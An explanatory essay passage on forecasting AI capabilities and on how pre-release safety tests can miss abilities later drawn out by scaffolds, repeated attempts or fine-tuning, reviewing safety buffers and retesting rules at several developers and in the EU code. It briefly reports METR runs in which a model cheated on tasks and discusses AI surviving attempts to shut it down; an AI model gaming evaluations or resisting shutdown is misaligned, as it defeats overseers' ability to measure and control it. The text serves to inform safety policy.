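Even new models have seldom brought a very large jump in average ability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Instead, he found progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days and no very large jumps. If that much extra training did not produce a very large jump, it would be surprising if better software around an unchanged model did.

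The clearest acceleration also came with new training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of ability began to rise faster around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It notes that this may apply mainly to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasters' recent surprises also came from new models. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within two months, she considered her forecasts much too low because of Claude Opus 4.6.

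New abilities in a single field are easier to find. They usually appear when somebody supplies a missing tool or a much better method, as with GPT-4 and the laboratory robot. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, argued in December 2025 that cybersecurity had this kind of overhang, and that more ability was appearing as people found better ways to draw it out. A commenter on the 2025 post had said that dramatic, superhuman abilities in narrow fields had not really turned up this way. But a jump in hacking ability could do serious damage even if it fell short of superhuman and the model's average score hardly moved.

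The use of AI can jump suddenly even if its abilities improve steadily. Aschenbrenner predicted one such jump, which he called a "sonic boom". Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to build a chatbot into their procedures. He expected AI that could work like a remote employee to arrive before many of them had finished, and to be much easier to install. Suppose an insurer needs 18 months to redesign its claims process around a chatbot. After 12 months, an agent appears that can use the insurer's existing software after a week of preparation. The insurer abandons the redesign and gets the whole benefit almost at once.

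Many programmers used autocomplete and closely supervised agents before the better models of November 2025, so programmers did not skip the intermediate products. Companies with slower procedures could still skip them, the way Aschenbrenner expected. But the remote employee he described isn't available to them yet, judging by how often OpenAI's agents fail at the company's own research tasks.

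## How should forecasts and safety tests allow for the lag?

A forecaster should check which parts already exist, then give separate dates for a first demonstration and for dependable use. The lag also affects safety testing, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A developer therefore has to add protections before test results reach the level it considers dangerous.

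### From a task to two dates

Suppose a landlord with several hundred flats wants to know when an AI agent could handle tenants' repair requests. A forecaster could work through five steps:

1. Name the task and the standard. The agent has to read a tenant's message and photographs, judge how urgent the repair is, book a tradesperson and confirm the date. Handling one request from start to finish counts as a demonstration. Dependable use begins when staff stop checking the bookings, which the landlord will allow once fewer than 1 in 200 goes wrong.
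2. List the necessary parts. These are a model that reads text and images, records of the flats, access to tradespeople's calendars, a way to telephone those who don't take online bookings, and authority to spend money.
3. Find out which parts are missing or unreliable by testing each one separately. Suppose they all exist, but the model misjudges the urgency of 12 out of 300 old requests. That is 4%, or eight times the permitted error rate.
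4. Choose comparable cases. This agent works through ordinary software, so the language-model agents of recent years are a better guide than robots. Their first versions mostly took days or months, and dependable ones took roughly one to three years.
5. State both dates, with ranges. The forecaster might give an even chance of a demonstration within 2 months and of dependable use within 18, with one chance in five that dependable use takes more than four years.

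The third step also gives a rough check on the second date. The error rate has to halve three times to fall from 4% to 0.5%. If it halves whenever time horizons double, that takes about 11 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or 21 months at the older doubling time of seven months. The slower estimate may be more accurate, because AI seems to improve more slowly at office work than at the software tasks on which the trend is based. The one-in-five chance of a long delay allows for parts nobody has thought of, and for the failed projects that are missing from any list of famous cases.

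### The same chance every month

A median wait is easy to misread. Somebody who hears "about six months" may assume that nothing will happen for the first five. The simplest correction is to suppose that success is equally likely in every month until it happens. If the median wait is m months, the chance of success within t months is

1 − 0.5^(t/m)

With k times as many independent teams, all equally good, the exponent becomes kt/m. Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the median wait.

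| Time allowed | Chance with a 6-month median | Chance with twice as many teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 21% |
| 3 months | 29% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 75% |
| 12 months | 75% | 94% |
| 24 months | 94% | Over 99% |

The model is most misleading when a part is still missing. If the last part will arrive in eight months, the chance of success within three months is zero, however many teams try. The chance within 12 months is 37%, because teams have only four months to work after the part arrives.

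Forecasters usually don't know whether all the parts exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and a 50% chance that one is missing and will not arrive for at least two years. The chance of success within a year is then about 38%, half the figure in the table. If a year passes without success, the chance that all the parts exist falls to 20%, so the chance of success in the next six months is only 10%. The simple model would still give 50%, because it assumes the same chance of success each month regardless of past failures.

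Teams are seldom fully independent either. If they all use the same AI model and copy one another's scaffolds, they will tend to fail for the same reasons, so doubling the number of teams adds much less than the table implies. The model behind the table also suits first demonstrations better than dependable use, which takes many trials to establish.

### What a test before release can miss

A test result shows how a model performed in a particular scaffold, with a limited budget, at one time. Starace cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified with a low-effort set-up and 62% with a high-effort one. He says METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original work on time horizons, and less for the others. The customers of a popular model can together put in far more work than that within a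 day of its release.

Users can also make many more attempts than testers. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 2% of the time, a tester who runs it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success. Somebody who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough to do harm, provided the person can tell which attempt worked.

Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend testing for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned much of this into company rules. Testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, because a refusal can hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds and expert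 prompts.

Practice has fallen short of such rules. Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2024 review, still included in its record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or picking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the forum post *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, said the tests had missed a significant amount of ability, but the models were so far below the danger levels that it hardly mattered. That defence gets weaker as models become more capable.

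In late 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that summarised long transcripts, but both seemed to do worse than METR's own. The estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes.

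METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models could progress in the next six months. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of growth rates, and assumed that OpenAI might have been using an equally good model privately for some time before the release. At the 97.5th percentile, the projection reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought even 20 hours would be too little for an AI to speed up AI research tenfold or survive on its own while people tried to shut it down, so it judged those risks low. This approach covers later models as well as better scaffolds for the current one.

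Later results suggest the projection was less cautious than it looked. By February 2026, METR's central estimate for a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. The bound applied only to OpenAI, METR had since revised its tasks, and the estimate for Opus was very uncertain. Even so, a central estimate should not usually come this close to a near-worst-case projection two months before the projected date.

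The evaluation also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which METR did not verify, that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Tests run out of hard tasks as well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated. Once a model passes almost every task, testers can no longer measure how far it is below a dangerous level.

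### Acting below the danger level

Davidson and colleagues use the term "safety buffer" for the gap between the level of ability a developer considers dangerous and the lower level that triggers protections. Setting the trigger lower keeps later enhancements from making a model dangerous before it is protected. If a model would be dangerous once it could do 60% of a set of tasks, and better scaffolds might add 15 percentage points before the next test, the developer should add protections at 45%.

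A developer can also make the test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 rules counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model that succeeded only one time in ten on each task would therefore still trigger the protections.

Anthropic required another early buffer to be sixfold in effective compute, which combines the growth in training compute with the benefit of better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor g before the next test and enhancements are worth a further factor e, the buffer has to be at least g × e. If the next test comes after fourfold growth, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for enhancements. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' review were worth more than 5, which would need a buffer of at least 20 with the same growth.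 Current models probably need less, but 1.5 leaves little room for a new tool.

In practice, Anthropic could not show that it had a sixfold buffer. Its 2024 review says the tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish one, and its methods could not confidently predict a buffer's size. The company relied instead on rough predictions, arguing that abilities were still improving fairly smoothly.

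### Retesting rules

| Anthropic's policy | When to assess models again | Allowance for later gains |
|---|---|---|
| First version, September 2023 | Every three months | Sixfold buffer in effective compute |
| May 2025 | After fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of better elicitation methods | Some headroom, with informal forecasts |
| July 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months | No fixed multiple |

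The 2025 rule measured enhancements in months because Anthropic had no better unit. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six after finishing one round of tests three days late, saying that more time would avoid rushed work. *anthropic rewrote its rsp* objected that a promise to check "routinely" whether six months had passed was weaker than a promise to test at least every six months. The rule still required Anthropic to treat a model as having reached a threshold unless it could show that this was unlikely.

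Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this system with Risk Reports covering every publicly deployed model. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports go further than the documents usually published with a model, because they assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

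Regular reports on all public models should help Anthropic catch late enhancements by bringing older models back to its attention. However, the policy calls for test results but doesn't limit their age or require testers to rerun old tests in new scaffolds, so Anthropic could publish on schedule and still miss a gain in a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

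Under the new policy, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI itself plausibly caused. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the first use of this clause. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated one day earlier says, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. A trigger based on expectations serves the purpose of a buffer without requiring a number, but outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement about when to use it.

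OpenAI also acted on incomplete evidence in 2026. On 18 August, it announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after a security incident and preliminary signs that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI describes the level as what the model can do "with the right tools and access", so testing the model alone would not show whether it had reached it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

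Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* accounts for the time between tests. The February 2025 version sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level has to grow if progress speeds up or testing becomes less frequent.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the same ground in more detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to several things that bear on the lag:

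- They test with up-to-date elicitation methods, adjusting the scaffold, tools and computing budget and using fine-tuning, so that the set-up matches what users and attackers could realistically build.
- They include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for tests that missed some ability.
- They run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, which can depend on time, compute or new tools.
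- They update their report to the EU's AI Office if further training, tools or more computing power per task materially change what a model can do. For their most capable models they do so at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The code lists the right causes, including new tools for an unchanged model, which a rule based only on training compute would miss. But it doesn't specify how large the safety margin should be, so two companies could both follow it with very different margins.

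### Is a bigger buffer always safer?

A small buffer can leave a dangerous model unprotected between tests, while a large one puts costly restrictions on models that would never have become dangerous. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. For a company that spends $50 million a month on running a model, that would be $10 million a month. If the monitoring would prevent a disaster costing $2 billion, it is worth paying for in any month when the chance of that disaster exceeds 0.5%.

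The company might decide differently, because it pays for the monitoring while other people would suffer most of the harm. This is the main reason for outside rules on buffers. Buffers can also burden other people, for instance when a filter against biological weapons blocks an ordinary medical question. Anthropic lets some trusted users work without certain filters, which makes a large buffer easier to tolerate.

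Holding back a model has much greater drawbacks than monitoring it, because customers lose whatever the model would have done for them and competitors may not wait. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company stopped general releases of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it does show that one company's large buffer may not make the world much safer.

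These costs are a reason to use different buffers for different protections. Logging and automatic monitoring can start when test results are still far below the danger level, because a false alarm costs little. Withholding a model is the most expensive step, so a developer can save it for results much closer to that level. Davidson and colleagues add that monitoring can reduce the buffer a developer needs. If the developer can see customers building something dangerous, it can limit their access or remove a feature before the next scheduled test.

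### Models that nobody can recall

That option disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy the model and run it privately. The developer cannot see what people build with it, force them to install a safer version or stop them from removing its safety training. If a test finds a new danger six months later, the developer can warn people but cannot recall the model.

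Changing such a model is also far cheaper than training one, so a group that could not afford the training could still afford to adapt an existing model. According to Davidson and colleagues, training GPT-4 took about $50 million of computing, whereas fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost under $500,000 and sometimes under $5,000.

The buffer for open weights therefore has to cover years of enhancements rather than the months until the next test. Suppose that every six months, better methods improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 1.5 would. A company that controls access and retests twice a year has to allow for a factor of 1.5. If people use an open model for three years, its developer has to allow for 1.5⁶, or about 11. That may be too high, because the gains would probably slow as people used up the easy improvements, but the allowance would still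 be much larger than for a closed model.

The added danger may shrink over time even if the model's ability grows, because three years later an attacker could probably use a better model and defenders would have better tools. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model and find weaknesses its developer missed. A large buffer gives up some of these benefits, so it is easiest to justify for abilities that could cause irreversible harm and that no other available model provides.

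A developer could also release a model in stages, offering it through the developer's own servers for some months before publishing the weights. People often find the first working combinations within months, so they could reveal some of what the tests had missed while the developer could still withdraw access. Staged release would not reveal combinations that need a part nobody has made yet. Closed models carry some of the same risk, because thieves can copy their weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for this by requiring a safety margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing and improved it.
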